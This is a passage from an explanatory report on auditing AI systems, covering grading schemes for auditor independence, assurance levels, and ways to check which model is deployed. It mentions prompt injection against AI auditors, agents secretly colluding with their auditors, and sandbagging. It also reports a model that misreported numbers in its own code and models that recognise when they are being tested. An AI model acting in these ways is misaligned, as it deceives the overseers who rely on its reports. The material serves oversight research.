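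|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud; the model family, vendor and tools differ |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No trained component; others can repeat the key checks without the auditee |

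An audit reports all three grades, and its overall grade is the lowest of them, min(P, S, E). For example, suppose a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the auditee's own model on reports that the audited agent wrote. That audit scores P = 3, S = 0 and E = 0, so its overall grade is 0.

If either side refuses to disclose which components it uses, S cannot exceed 1. A human who repeats a check by hand counts as grade 3 for that check, because people share no software with the AI. The protocol also requires a named person to sign the opinion, whatever work the AI did.

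Certisyn applied the scheme to its own register and gave itself P2 and E2. Ghanem and Al-Bander report this only as a worked example, because a company is at P0 when it grades itself.

### Shared blind spots

The S axis comes from reliability engineering, which has long dealt with backup systems that fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. AI systems built on the same model have even more in common, so a hidden instruction that works on the audited system is likely to work on an AI auditor from the same model family.

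Suppose that the auditee misses a share *a* of all faults and the auditor misses a share *b*. If their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, then

chance that both miss = *ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

If the auditor's check and another check each miss 10% of faults, 1% of faults escape both when their misses are uncorrelated. That rises to 10% when the misses are perfectly correlated, because the auditor then catches nothing the other check missed.

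To estimate the correlation, Ghanem and Al-Bander use the common-cause share, which is the proportion of a reviewer's misses that come from causes affecting both reviewers. For an auditor from the same family as the auditee, they set it at 0.90. Out of 10,000 faults, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The auditee misses 1,000.
2. Of these, 900 have a common cause, so the auditor misses them too.
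3. That leaves 100 faults that the auditee missed for reasons of its own. Apart from the common causes, the auditor misses only about 1.1% of faults, so it catches 99 of these.
4. The auditor has therefore caught 99 of the 1,000 missed faults, or 9.9%. A fully independent auditor with the same miss rate would have caught 900.
5. An internal team might not report everything its AI finds. If it reports a fault with a probability of 0.6, about 59 of the 1,000 missed faults come to light, or 5.9%.

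The two systems both miss 901 of the 10,000 faults, which matches the formula with *ρ* at about 0.89.

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values 0.90 and 0.6 rather than measuring them, and they report that the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as the two values vary over a plausible range. For the higher S grades, they set the common-cause share at 0.70, 0.46 and 0.05, which raises the catch rate before reporting to 29.0%, 50.9% and 85.9%, respectively.

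Only the 0.46 has any link to measurements of AI. In another researcher's experiment, nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a common-cause share of 0.46. But those judges rated text, and nobody has shown that the figure applies to audits. The 0.05 comes from an engineering standard for electronics.

Adding more auditors from the same family barely helps in this model. If every member of the family misses the same 9% of faults, a hundred of them still miss that 9%. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that data on pairs of reviewers cannot establish that such a floor on missed faults exists. Some faults may be hard to catch but not impossible, so each extra reviewer would still have some chance. For the nine-judge figures, a model with a floor predicts that all nine reviewers miss 4.64% of faults,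 while a model without one predicts 0.94%, and both fit the same data on pairs. Ghanem and Al-Bander accepted the point and now treat their floors as upper limits.

### Eight audits compared

Ghanem and Al-Bander then applied the model to eight possible audits of an AI agent that checks a company's purchases. The agent might obey a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, miss a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, or secretly cooperate with the AI that audits it, or an operator might rewrite its log. The table gives each audit's chance of finding and reporting a fault the agent missed, first averaged over these four types of fault and then for the type the audit is least likely to catch.

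| Audit | (P, S, E) | Grade | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports on itself | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed logs | (2, 0, 2) | 0 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, unrelated AI, provider's logs | (3, 3, 1) | 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
| Internal team, unrelated AI, attested records | (1, 3, 3) | 1 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
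| Proposed minimum for high-risk systems | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| External firm, unrelated AI, attested records | (2, 3, 3) | 2 | 83.7% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, unrelated AI, attested records | (3, 3, 3) | 3 | 93.0% | 85.9% |

The worst case matters most if someone is trying to deceive the auditor, because they can choose the type of fault. The regulator's auditor with ordinary logs does well on average but has a worst case of zero, because the model assumes that a rewritten log and secret cooperation leave no trace in such logs. Under that assumption, even an excellent auditor would have a worst case of zero, and changing the 0.90 or the 0.6 wouldn't affect this result.

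In the worst case, an internal team with unrelated AI and attested records does about six times as well as an external firm that uses the auditee's model family. This suggests that an audit isn't independent just because an outside firm signed it. But the result is weak evidence for keeping audits in-house, because it depends on the guess that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Experiments on who pays auditors are better evidence on whether to keep audits in-house.

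The highest figures are also the least robust, because they depend on the assumption that a mix of unrelated AI systems shares only 5% of its blind spots with the auditee. If the share stays at 46% for the faults that fixed-rule checks can't settle, the figure for the external firm with attested records falls from 77.3% to 45.8%.

The model also leaves out false alarms and any faults that human auditors find themselves. None of its four faults requires E3 to expose it, so E2 and E3 always score the same. When Ghanem and Al-Bander add a fault in which the provider invents records before committing to them, every audit below E3 scores zero in the worst case, including the proposed minimum for high-risk systems.

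### The weakest link across three scales

Taking the lowest of P, S and E is harder to justify than taking the lowest grade among several records. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an adversary needs to succeed on only one axis. A captured auditor will approve false claims, an auditor with the same blind spots will miss the fault, and falsified records will appear to support claims that are untrue.

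They also raise a serious objection to their own rule, which is that the three scales don't share a unit. Nobody has shown that a 2 for control of the auditor is as good as a 2 for evidence. In the model, an audit graded (1, 2, 3) is weakest on S, although its grades make P look weakest, because its internal team reports 60% of what it finds while its AI catches only 50.9% of missed faults.

An audit's grade can also change because the scale changes, even if the audit stays the same. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, includes a grade for an internal department with its own reporting line. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale has no such grade. If they added one between P1 and P2, every external firm that the auditee pays would move from P2 to P3, and the audit by an external firm with attested records would rise from grade 2 to grade 3 overall.

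In the table, the internal team with attested records gets grade 1 and has a worst case of 51.6%, while the high-risk minimum gets grade 2 and has a worst case of 45.8%. A buyer who insisted on grade 2 would therefore reject the audit that works better in the model.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested whether another rule would do better by comparing several ways of combining the grades, using all 64 possible sets of grades. The average gave an audit more credit than its worst case deserved in 92.2% of sets, and the minimum did so in 26.6%. Multiplying the grades gave too much credit in 15.6% of sets but too little in 34.4%, compared with 23.4% for the minimum. The minimum, the average and the product were about equally good at ranking audits by their worst case. These results all come from the model and its declared parameters, so they can't show which rule would work best on real audits.

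The weakest-link rule is convincing for records because the evidence grades can be ranked from weakest to strongest. Across the three axes, the lowest grade is a useful warning that something is weak, but a poor pass mark. Ghanem and Al-Bander largely agree. They require auditors to publish all three grades and describe their minimum grades for different risk levels as placeholders.

### Software builds and other scales

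Software developers already grade records in a similar way. The Build track of SLSA, a public specification for protecting software from tampering before it reaches users, has levels from L0 to L3. L0 requires nothing. L1 requires provenance, a record of how someone built the package, which mainly helps catch mistakes. At L2, a hosted build platform generates and signs that record, which protects against tampering after the build. L3 requires a hardened platform to protect against tampering during the build. The step from L2 to L3 resembles the step from E2 to E3, since both move protection from the finished record to the process that makes it.

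SLSA grades different aspects of security on separate tracks instead of applying a weakest-link rule across them. According to SLSA's *Security levels*, this gives developers credit for progress on one aspect even if they have made none on another. The current version, SLSA 1.2, has separate tracks for builds and source code, so a project with secure builds and careless control of its source code keeps its high build level. This makes sense for encouraging developers to improve, but someone deciding whether to install the software still needs to look at the lower level.

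Srivastava also keeps grades separate, and adds one for how well a safeguard works, which the E scale does not measure. For a safety filter, L0 means that the filter exists. L1 means that someone has reviewed its design and found that the model cannot bypass it. L2 means that tests show it meets thresholds fixed in advance, and L3 means that an independent party has verified those tests. Because the grades are separate, a filter that blocks nothing could have flawless E3 records and still not get past L1.

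Srivastava's method also sets out how much testing such a claim needs. If a filter stops every dangerous request in 29 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. The tester would need 2,995 trials without a failure to be equally confident that the filter misses fewer than one in a thousand. Srivastava has so far demonstrated the method only on an invented refund agent.

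Two other proposals use the letter E for different things. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence that a released AI agent is soundly engineered. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) grades the evidence for privacy claims about AI built into operating systems.

| Grade | Ghanem and Al-Bander | Naik and colleagues | Chung and Badhe |
|---|---|---|---|
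| E0 | AI system's own account | Not possible to assess | Not used |
| E1 | Provider's logs | Documentation | Policy statement |
| E2 | Signed, witnessed records | Code or settings | Described design or inspectable settings |
| E3 | Records made under attested execution | Developer's own test runs, checked for integrity | Record of a run, or a completed evaluation |
| E4 | Not used | Published tests that anyone can rerun | Full validation, including tests after updates |
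| E5 | Not used | Tests by the assessor (E5a) or an independent party (E5b) | Not used |

Depending on the grading scheme, "E3" can mean either a record the company could not have invented or a set of tests the company ran on itself, so a contract that asks for E3 evidence has to name the scheme.

Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, applied their scale to public documents about four features from Apple, Google and Microsoft. Of their 20 assessments, 18 rested on E2 evidence. The only E3 evidence was an independent examination of how Apple provisions its private cloud servers, which did not cover how the AI service behaves. Apple also offers researchers an environment for inspecting the system, but this counts as E2 until someone runs an experiment in it. The same rule is sensible for AI companies, because offering access does not show what a test would find.

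Other proposals limit what can be claimed from weak evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a checker that returns "verified" only on decisive evidence. With weaker evidence, it can return "supported" and list the assumptions a sceptic would have to accept. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a similar limit for papers at a leading AI conference. Researchers who met only its lowest tier of disclosure could describe what they had seen but could not claim that a model was below a danger threshold.

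All these schemes need someone to collect the evidence before anyone can grade it. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, reviewed 13 frameworks for auditing AI and found that they still relied mainly on documents and lacked continuous monitoring. Their own framework did well on a benchmark, but they designed that benchmark themselves, so the result is weak evidence of the framework's quality.

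Naik and colleagues tested how much the choice of evidence affects a grade. They had language models assess 30 public AI agents from their code and documentation, on a scale from 0 to 7 stripes. Because nobody had supplied evidence from actual runs, no agent could earn more than two stripes. Seventeen earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 could not be graded because the models had been given too few files. When the models assessed the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 agents got the same result. When they were given different files, only 11 of 22 did.

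## How are whole audits graded?

An auditor's verdict depends on how much the auditor saw as well as on how good each record is. A grade for a whole audit is meant to show how deeply the auditors looked, for how long, and how much they took on the company's word. Accountants use a two-level scale, and Brundage, Dreksler and their co-authors have proposed a four-level one for AI companies.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

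The two-step scale appears in IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international auditing standard. The standard covers almost any statement a company makes, except about its past financial results. This includes statements that it has complied with a law, so an auditor could apply the standard to an AI company's compliance claim.

Reasonable and limited assurance differ in how much risk the auditor may take of approving a materially wrong statement, meaning one wrong enough to matter to the people who rely on it. Reasonable assurance requires the auditor to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance allows a higher risk, as long as the work still raises readers' confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount.

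| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Company's internal controls | Consider how the company prepared its statement | Examine the design of the controls and confirm, by more than asking staff, that they exist |
| Tests | Fewer items, with more weight on staff explanations and broad comparisons | More items, with tests of whether controls worked and more evidence from outside the company |
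| Warning signs | Investigate until it is clear whether the statement is materially wrong | Reassess the risks and change the planned tests |
| Opinion | Nothing we found makes us believe the statement is materially wrong | The statement is correct in all material respects |

Suppose the safety filter was off for two days in March, but the head of safety has signed a statement that it ran all month. An auditor giving limited assurance might ask how the head of safety prepared the statement and compare the number of blocked requests in March with other months. Two missing days would lower the total by about 6%, which could pass for ordinary variation. If the auditor asked about the drop, a plausible answer from staff might be enough. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also look at who can switch the filter off, test whether the company's alarm for a stopped filter works, and check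 a sample of individual days.

A limited opinion is easy to misread. An auditor can truthfully report "We found nothing wrong" because the filter ran all month or because the auditor looked in the wrong place. The IAASB therefore requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the work and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Readers need the summary because limited assurance ranges from barely useful to just short of reasonable, and the standard sets no number for either level.

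Even reasonable assurance leaves some doubt, because auditors test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. At both assurance levels, they must ask the company for a written representation, a signed statement that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. They must compare this statement with their other evidence, but a company that has hidden a record well can still sign it.

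IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that an audit of financial statements gives reasonable assurance, while a review gives limited assurance. Most jurisdictions that are requiring checks on sustainability reports have started with limited assurance and plan to raise the level later. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend the lowest of their levels as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

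### The four AI Assurance Levels

The two lower AI Assurance Levels, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026 as part of a four-level scale, roughly correspond to limited and reasonable assurance. The two higher levels are for readers who suspect the company might lie. Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates below as highly uncertain. They expect automation to make audits cheaper, but think auditors may need to spend the savings on more thorough testing as the risks grow.

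| Level | Duration | Who audits | Rough cost | Forecast: feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One evaluation organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | An accredited lead auditor, with specialists where necessary | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
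| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

### AAL-1 and AAL-2: from the company's word to direct evidence

An AAL-1 audit examines one AI system. The auditors send requests to several versions of it through an API, the connection that outside software uses to reach a model. They can read the model's written reasoning and the scores it gives to possible next words, and they can switch its safety filters on and off. They learn much less about the company itself. They receive an organisation chart, a list of key staff, a few internal documents and the company's written statements about matters such as training. They run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, spend a limited time trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and interview key staff about who is responsible for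 what.

In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 conclusion, auditors who tested a system for three weeks report no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Like a limited-assurance opinion, this conclusion covers only what the auditors did not find. An AAL-1 audit can uncover dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its other documents. It cannot uncover abilities that take unusual skill to bring out, differences between the documents and what staff do, systems the company never mentioned, or deliberate concealment. For the example claim, the auditors could establish that the filter blocks dangerous requests when it is on, but they would have to take the company's word that it is on for customers.

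At AAL-2, direct evidence replaces the company's word as the main basis for the auditors' conclusion. The auditors still use company documents to plan their work, but they also see part of the inner workings of several important systems. They receive samples of training and testing logs, records of the company's computing use, reports of past incidents, and the company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They can also remove all of the model's safeguards to see how it behaves.

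With this access, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests to confirm that staff ran them as described. They look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, so they consider deception by the AI system before deception by the company. They also interview the safety, security, policy and product teams to compare daily practice with written policy.

AAL-2 auditors compute a statistical signature to check that customers are getting the model the auditors examined. The signature is a pattern in a model's answers that would look different if another model had written them. This would help with the first half of the example claim. It may not help with the second half, because researchers have hardly studied whether such signatures reveal a change to a filter or to a model's standing instructions.

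In the example conclusion for AAL-2, the auditors state positively that they reproduced the company's tests of the model's abilities and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for this model. Auditors at this level can catch negligence, selective reporting of favourable results, basic security failures, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine. But they assume that those areas are typical of the rest and that nobody is deceiving them, so they can miss problems in systems they did not sample, secret training runs, and well-planned fraud.

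### AAL-3 and AAL-4: looking for deception

AAL-3 is the first level at which audits cover deliberate deception by the company. Auditors may examine any system, process or decision, and they have full access to the weights and training data of every model. They read internal messages about safety and security, interview anyone relevant, and review major decisions as the company makes them. They also study the models' internal computations and run automated monitoring that flags changes in behaviour.

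Even with all this access, auditors could miss a model the company trained in secret, so they try to account for all its computing power. If the company's data centres could have done 100 units of work this year and the auditors can trace 97 to known projects, a secret training run can have used at most 3. This works only if the auditors know about every data centre, and it can't detect that someone switched off a filter, because that takes no extra computing power.

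At AAL-3, auditors might conclude that they can continuously see all major training runs and deployments, and that the computing records rule out any secret run above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues think such an audit would detect most concealment and corner-cutting. It could still fail if several parties colluded, or if someone corrupted the monitoring equipment or compromised the hardware before delivery. They accept that someone who expects the company to exploit every chance to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

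AAL-4, the level for that sceptic, is modelled on arms control, where inspectors have to assume that the other side will cheat if it can. Auditors inspect buildings at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. Several teams with no shared dependencies repeat the work, and other specialists try to defeat the monitoring. Remote attestations and tamper-evident logs cover the whole infrastructure.

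The auditors could then conclude that the company had kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous tasks, even allowing for attempts at evasion. They should be able to detect fairly small secret training runs and hidden copies of a model without its safeguards. The remaining risks are an evasion technique that nobody has thought of and an unknown flaw in a trusted cryptographic method. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety.

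### How the forecasts have held up

Brundage and colleagues were safe in claiming that AAL-1 was already feasible, since they could cite an existing review of a risk report by Anthropic as one of the first examples.

AAL-2 was forecast to become feasible in early to mid-2026, provided that companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that most outside evaluators had still not had access to developers' live internal systems. The forecast could still be right, because AAL-2 can be feasible before it is common and does not require access to everything. But comparing policy with practice is hard without seeing the systems that staff use, so AAL-2 was probably still uncommon.

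Expecting AAL-3 by early 2027 looks too optimistic. It calls for training records with cryptographic evidence of where they came from, and Brundage and colleagues give proof of training as an example. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype of their design for such proofs to take about 36 months. That estimate may be too cautious, because proofs about single answers have become much faster in two years. Existing methods, such as vetting auditors thoroughly and having them work inside the company, could also get audits part of the way to AAL-3, but they would be hard to use at many companies at once.

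Reaching AAL-4 by late 2027 is even less likely. Proofs of inference now work for very large models, but AAL-4 needs comparable evidence about training, settings and hardware across a whole company. Both forecasts assumed significant investment would begin soon.

### Correct findings that mislead

Auditors can be right about everything they examined and still give readers a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

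- The auditors examine the wrong system. They confirm that the filter works in the company's best-known chatbot, while the company also runs research models, previews for partners and special versions for particular customers, some with fewer restrictions.
- The configuration changes. The weights stay the same, but someone relaxes the filter's threshold, gives the model a new tool or sends some requests to a different model. Evaluators have found providers switching to weaker or compressed models at busy times without telling them, and updating a model in the middle of an evaluation.
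- Safe parts make an unsafe whole. The filter correctly passes ten harmless-looking requests from ten accounts, and one person combines the answers into something dangerous. Researchers demonstrated this tactic before anyone discovered real users trying it.
- The auditors check the wrong security boundary. The company protects its public service well but stores the model's weights carelessly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model with no filter at all. At least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

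A changed configuration or the wrong choice of system could make the example claim false, because the claim is about the model customers are using now. Split-up requests and stolen weights would leave the claim true but much less reassuring.

Higher levels exclude more of these errors. An AAL-1 audit excludes few, an AAL-2 audit deals with some changes in configuration by checking that customers get the audited model, and by AAL-3 only a narrow, well-defined set of errors should remain. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This is sound advice for deciding whether a company is safe, but a customer who only wants to know whether one filter is on may get a better answer for less money from a narrow audit, if the report states exactly which system and settings the auditors examined.

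### When should a conclusion lapse?

Under IAASB's standard, an auditor has no duty to keep testing after the date of the report, but must respond if facts emerge that would have changed it. This works for a statement about what happened in March, which will be just as true or false next year, but not for the example claim, because someone could switch off a filter the day after the report is signed.

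Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. A material change in any of them would suspend or downgrade the certificate until the auditors had reviewed the change.

How often auditors need to check something depends on how quickly it can change. They could assess a company's decision-making and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor settings and the model's behaviour.

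There is no agreed definition of a material change. A company that updates its systems daily would never hold a valid certificate if every small edit suspended it, but the company could weaken its filter and keep the certificate if only a new model counted. The definition probably has to depend on the claim being verified. If the claim is that the filter is on, any change to the filter's settings is material, while a new design for the chat window is not.

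### When auditors cannot see enough

An auditor who lacks the access to reach a conclusion still has to report something. Kim and colleagues make this the first of four possible ratings:

1. The auditors did not have enough access to evaluate the system.
2. They had enough access, and the system falls short of baseline expectations in the industry.
3. They had enough access, and the system meets the baseline, but they found no evidence that it follows best practice.
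4. They had enough access, and the system meets best practice and the state of the art.

A company therefore cannot earn a better rating by withholding files. The numbering is awkward, though, because a 1 looks worse than a 2, even though a system rated 1 might be excellent and one rated 2 has known failings.

When evidence is missing, the IAASB's standard requires the auditor to qualify the opinion, decline to give one or withdraw. It reserves an adverse opinion for cases where the auditor has found a material error. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. That is reasonable for an unexplained refusal, since a company with good evidence usually gains by showing it. But privacy law or export controls can prevent disclosure, so the report should state what the company withheld and the reason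 it gave.

The ratings from Kim and colleagues describe how good a system is, while the AI Assurance Levels describe how sure the auditors are of their conclusions. An AAL-3 audit could therefore conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. A rating of 4 means that the auditors had "adequate" access, but it doesn't indicate how long they spent on the audit.

The ratings have also had little testing so far. Kim and colleagues tried their method on a tool for tagging business documents, interviewing four employees, and on a tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven people. They had used the first case to develop their scoring criteria, so only the second was a fresh test. Six experts also gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. Neither the trials nor the experts' opinions show how the method would work at a leading AI company with secrets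 to protect.

### Full access to unreliable records

Ghanem and Al-Bander treat access and evidence grade as independent. An auditor can have full access to a company and still find no records trustworthy enough to grade above E1.

| | Company could have invented the records | Company could not have invented the records |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor sees little | A few extracts from the company's own log | One attested score from a test in a sealed area |
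| Auditor sees everything | All weights, logs and messages, with no outside protection | The same material with attestations and witnessed logs |

The "direct evidence" of an AAL-2 audit therefore includes both safety tests that the auditors rerun and company logs of earlier tests. When auditors rerun a test, they produce the result themselves, and the company could falsify it only by giving them the wrong model. When they read a log, they still rely on the company's account, though a more detailed one. AAL-3 is the first level to require cryptographic protection for logs, so an AAL-2 audit could rest largely on E1 records, and a reader should ask for the grade of the evidence as well as the level of the audit.

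### Criticism of the levels

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that neither the AI Assurance Levels nor similar schemes audit whether the people involved understand their own work. This matters more as AI systems take over research. A named person may have approved every release, as the rules require, without being able to follow the analysis an AI system wrote. The levels include staff interviews from AAL-1 upwards and a review of safety culture at AAL-3, but these are meant to establish how the company makes decisions. The objection is a good one, but it may not require a new scale, because auditors could use the same interviews to ask staff to explain the results they signed off.

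It is also doubtful whether AAL-1 deserves to be called an audit. Brundage and colleagues concede that it would not qualify under some standards in other fields, but say it still provides meaningful evidence beyond a company's self-assessment. That is fair, but the label "limited assurance" may overstate the assurance AAL-1 provides. Even for limited assurance, the IAASB expects auditors to judge whether important written representations are reasonable and consistent with the other evidence, whereas AAL-1 auditors take them largely at face value.

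Each level also combines duration, access and methods, so a real audit may not fit any single level. If a company gave auditors complete access to one safety system for three weeks, the audit would have the duration of AAL-1 and, for that system, the access of AAL-3. Grading it AAL-1 would understate the auditors' access, while grading it AAL-3 would suggest that they had examined the whole company. Accountants have a partial solution, since the IAASB allows one report to give separate conclusions on different matters at different levels of assurance.

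The most important gap is that the levels rank audits by inputs such as time and access rather than by how many errors the auditors catch. More access ought to help, but an inexperienced team could spend a year inside a company and miss what a better team would find in a month. Brundage and colleagues call their levels preliminary sketches and suggest several ways to measure quality, such as having a second team repeat an audit with the same access or having specialists try to fool the monitoring. Ghanem and Al-Bander also propose that auditors publish their rate of false alarms where it has been measured. A direct test would be to switch off a filter on a test system for an hour, without telling the auditors, and see whether they notice.

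## Which claims can an auditor check today?

Auditors could confirm some of an AI company's claims in a week, but could not settle others even after years inside the company. The claims below range from the identity of a model to the safety of the whole system. Auditors can carry out several of the most useful procedures without cryptography: they can compare the served model's answers with the audited model's, repeat a sample of tests, trace a release through its dated records, and interview staff.

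### Which model is deployed

Providers usually declare which model they are serving by naming it on a price list or in the server's reply. Asking the model what it is gives no better evidence. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models standing instructions to say they were Meta's Llama, and the models generally did.

The best checkable record that a company is running the model that was tested is a remote attestation or proof of inference tied to that model's fingerprint. Attestation can run without slowing a server much. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of less than 3% in total output on an H100 handling 64 simultaneous requests to a small model. If the company offers neither record, the auditor can statistically compare the deployed model's answers with those of the tested model.

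The comparison is most sensitive when the auditor can rerun requests with the model's weights and the server's random numbers. In *DiFR* (2025), this method distinguished a model from its 4-bit version almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The auditor has to allow for small differences, though. When Cai and colleagues turned off random word choice and sent 100 questions to several providers, the answers never exactly matched those from their local copy, probably because of rounding and software differences.

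Outsiders who see only a model's text have a harder task. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell a model's style from that of a compressed version of the same model, but the programs were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% accuracy in telling unrelated models apart. A statistical comparison of whole batches of answers also failed to detect the compressed version when it produced only a fifth of the answers.

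*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a more successful test. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and uses a local copy of the promised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. The auditor first adjusts for shifts across the whole batch, because honest providers choose different settings that make all the answers more or less surprising. The auditor then counts the answers that are still far too surprising to have come from the promised model, and compares the count with a threshold based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

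The trial used 143,955 real responses, including some from 26 services that appeared to be honest. The test wrongly flagged each of these services at most 6.9% of the time. To simulate cheating, the researchers replaced a tenth of the answers with another model's. The test caught this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, for less than $0.16 in fees per audit. Two older tests caught nothing when they were set to accept the same range of honest settings.

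All three weaker results involved the previous version of the same Qwen model. In one of them, the test never detected the old version when it produced a tenth of the answers, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it produced a quarter. This is a serious gap for an auditor, because an old version left running on some servers is one of the more likely ways for a company's claim to be false. The test also requires the promised model's weights, so customers of a closed model cannot use it.

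Substitution happens, at least among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 connections sold by three such services. Eleven failed a test that compares a model's answers with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a failed identity test as supporting evidence of substitution rather than proof, and warn that passing does not show which model will answer later requests.

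Continuous monitoring can help detect later changes at very low cost. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens and found 37 suspected undisclosed changes on 29 services. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. It would cost about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

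However, only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on a large marketplace returned these probabilities. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need probabilities. It finds prompts for which tiny changes to a model visibly alter its answers. The researchers tried it on 131 services from 34 providers.

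A company could cheat by sending questions it recognises as an audit to the real model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Auditors should therefore use ordinary accounts and new questions or, better still, recheck a random sample of answers that customers have already received.

### What a safety test found

Companies usually report test results in a system card, a document published with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, presents the company's test results, describes its safeguards and gives its own judgement of the risks. An attested test run would be the best record of a score. Without one, the auditor can rerun some of the tests:

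1. Draw tests at random from everything the company ran, including tests it did not publish.
2. Obtain the same model version, instructions, tools, number of attempts and grading rules.
3. Decide in advance how large a difference would count as a disagreement.
4. Run the tests and read some of the transcripts, because an automatic grader can be wrong and so can the person who checks it.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the researcher peralice describes nearly making the second kind of mistake. An automatic grader had marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice suspected a fault in the grader. The grader was right, and the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

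The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose a company reports that its model gave harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests. An auditor who repeats 200 requests should expect four harmful answers, but chance alone could produce anything from none to eight. A true rate of 3% would give six on average, so the auditor could not tell the two rates apart. With 2,000 requests, the expected numbers are 40 and 60, and a model with a true rate of 2% would rarely give 60 harmful answers by chance.

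A modified model can score almost the same as the original, so the auditor has to check the fingerprint as well as the score. Cai and colleagues found that a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 77.84% on a broad knowledge test, against 78.17% for the original. Even if both match, the auditor cannot tell from the rerun whether the tests measured the right dangers or whether the model behaves the same way outside them.

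### When the model recognises the test

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

This measures what models can recognise when asked. It doesn't show whether a model recognised the test while taking it, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it thought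 it was being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did contain one.

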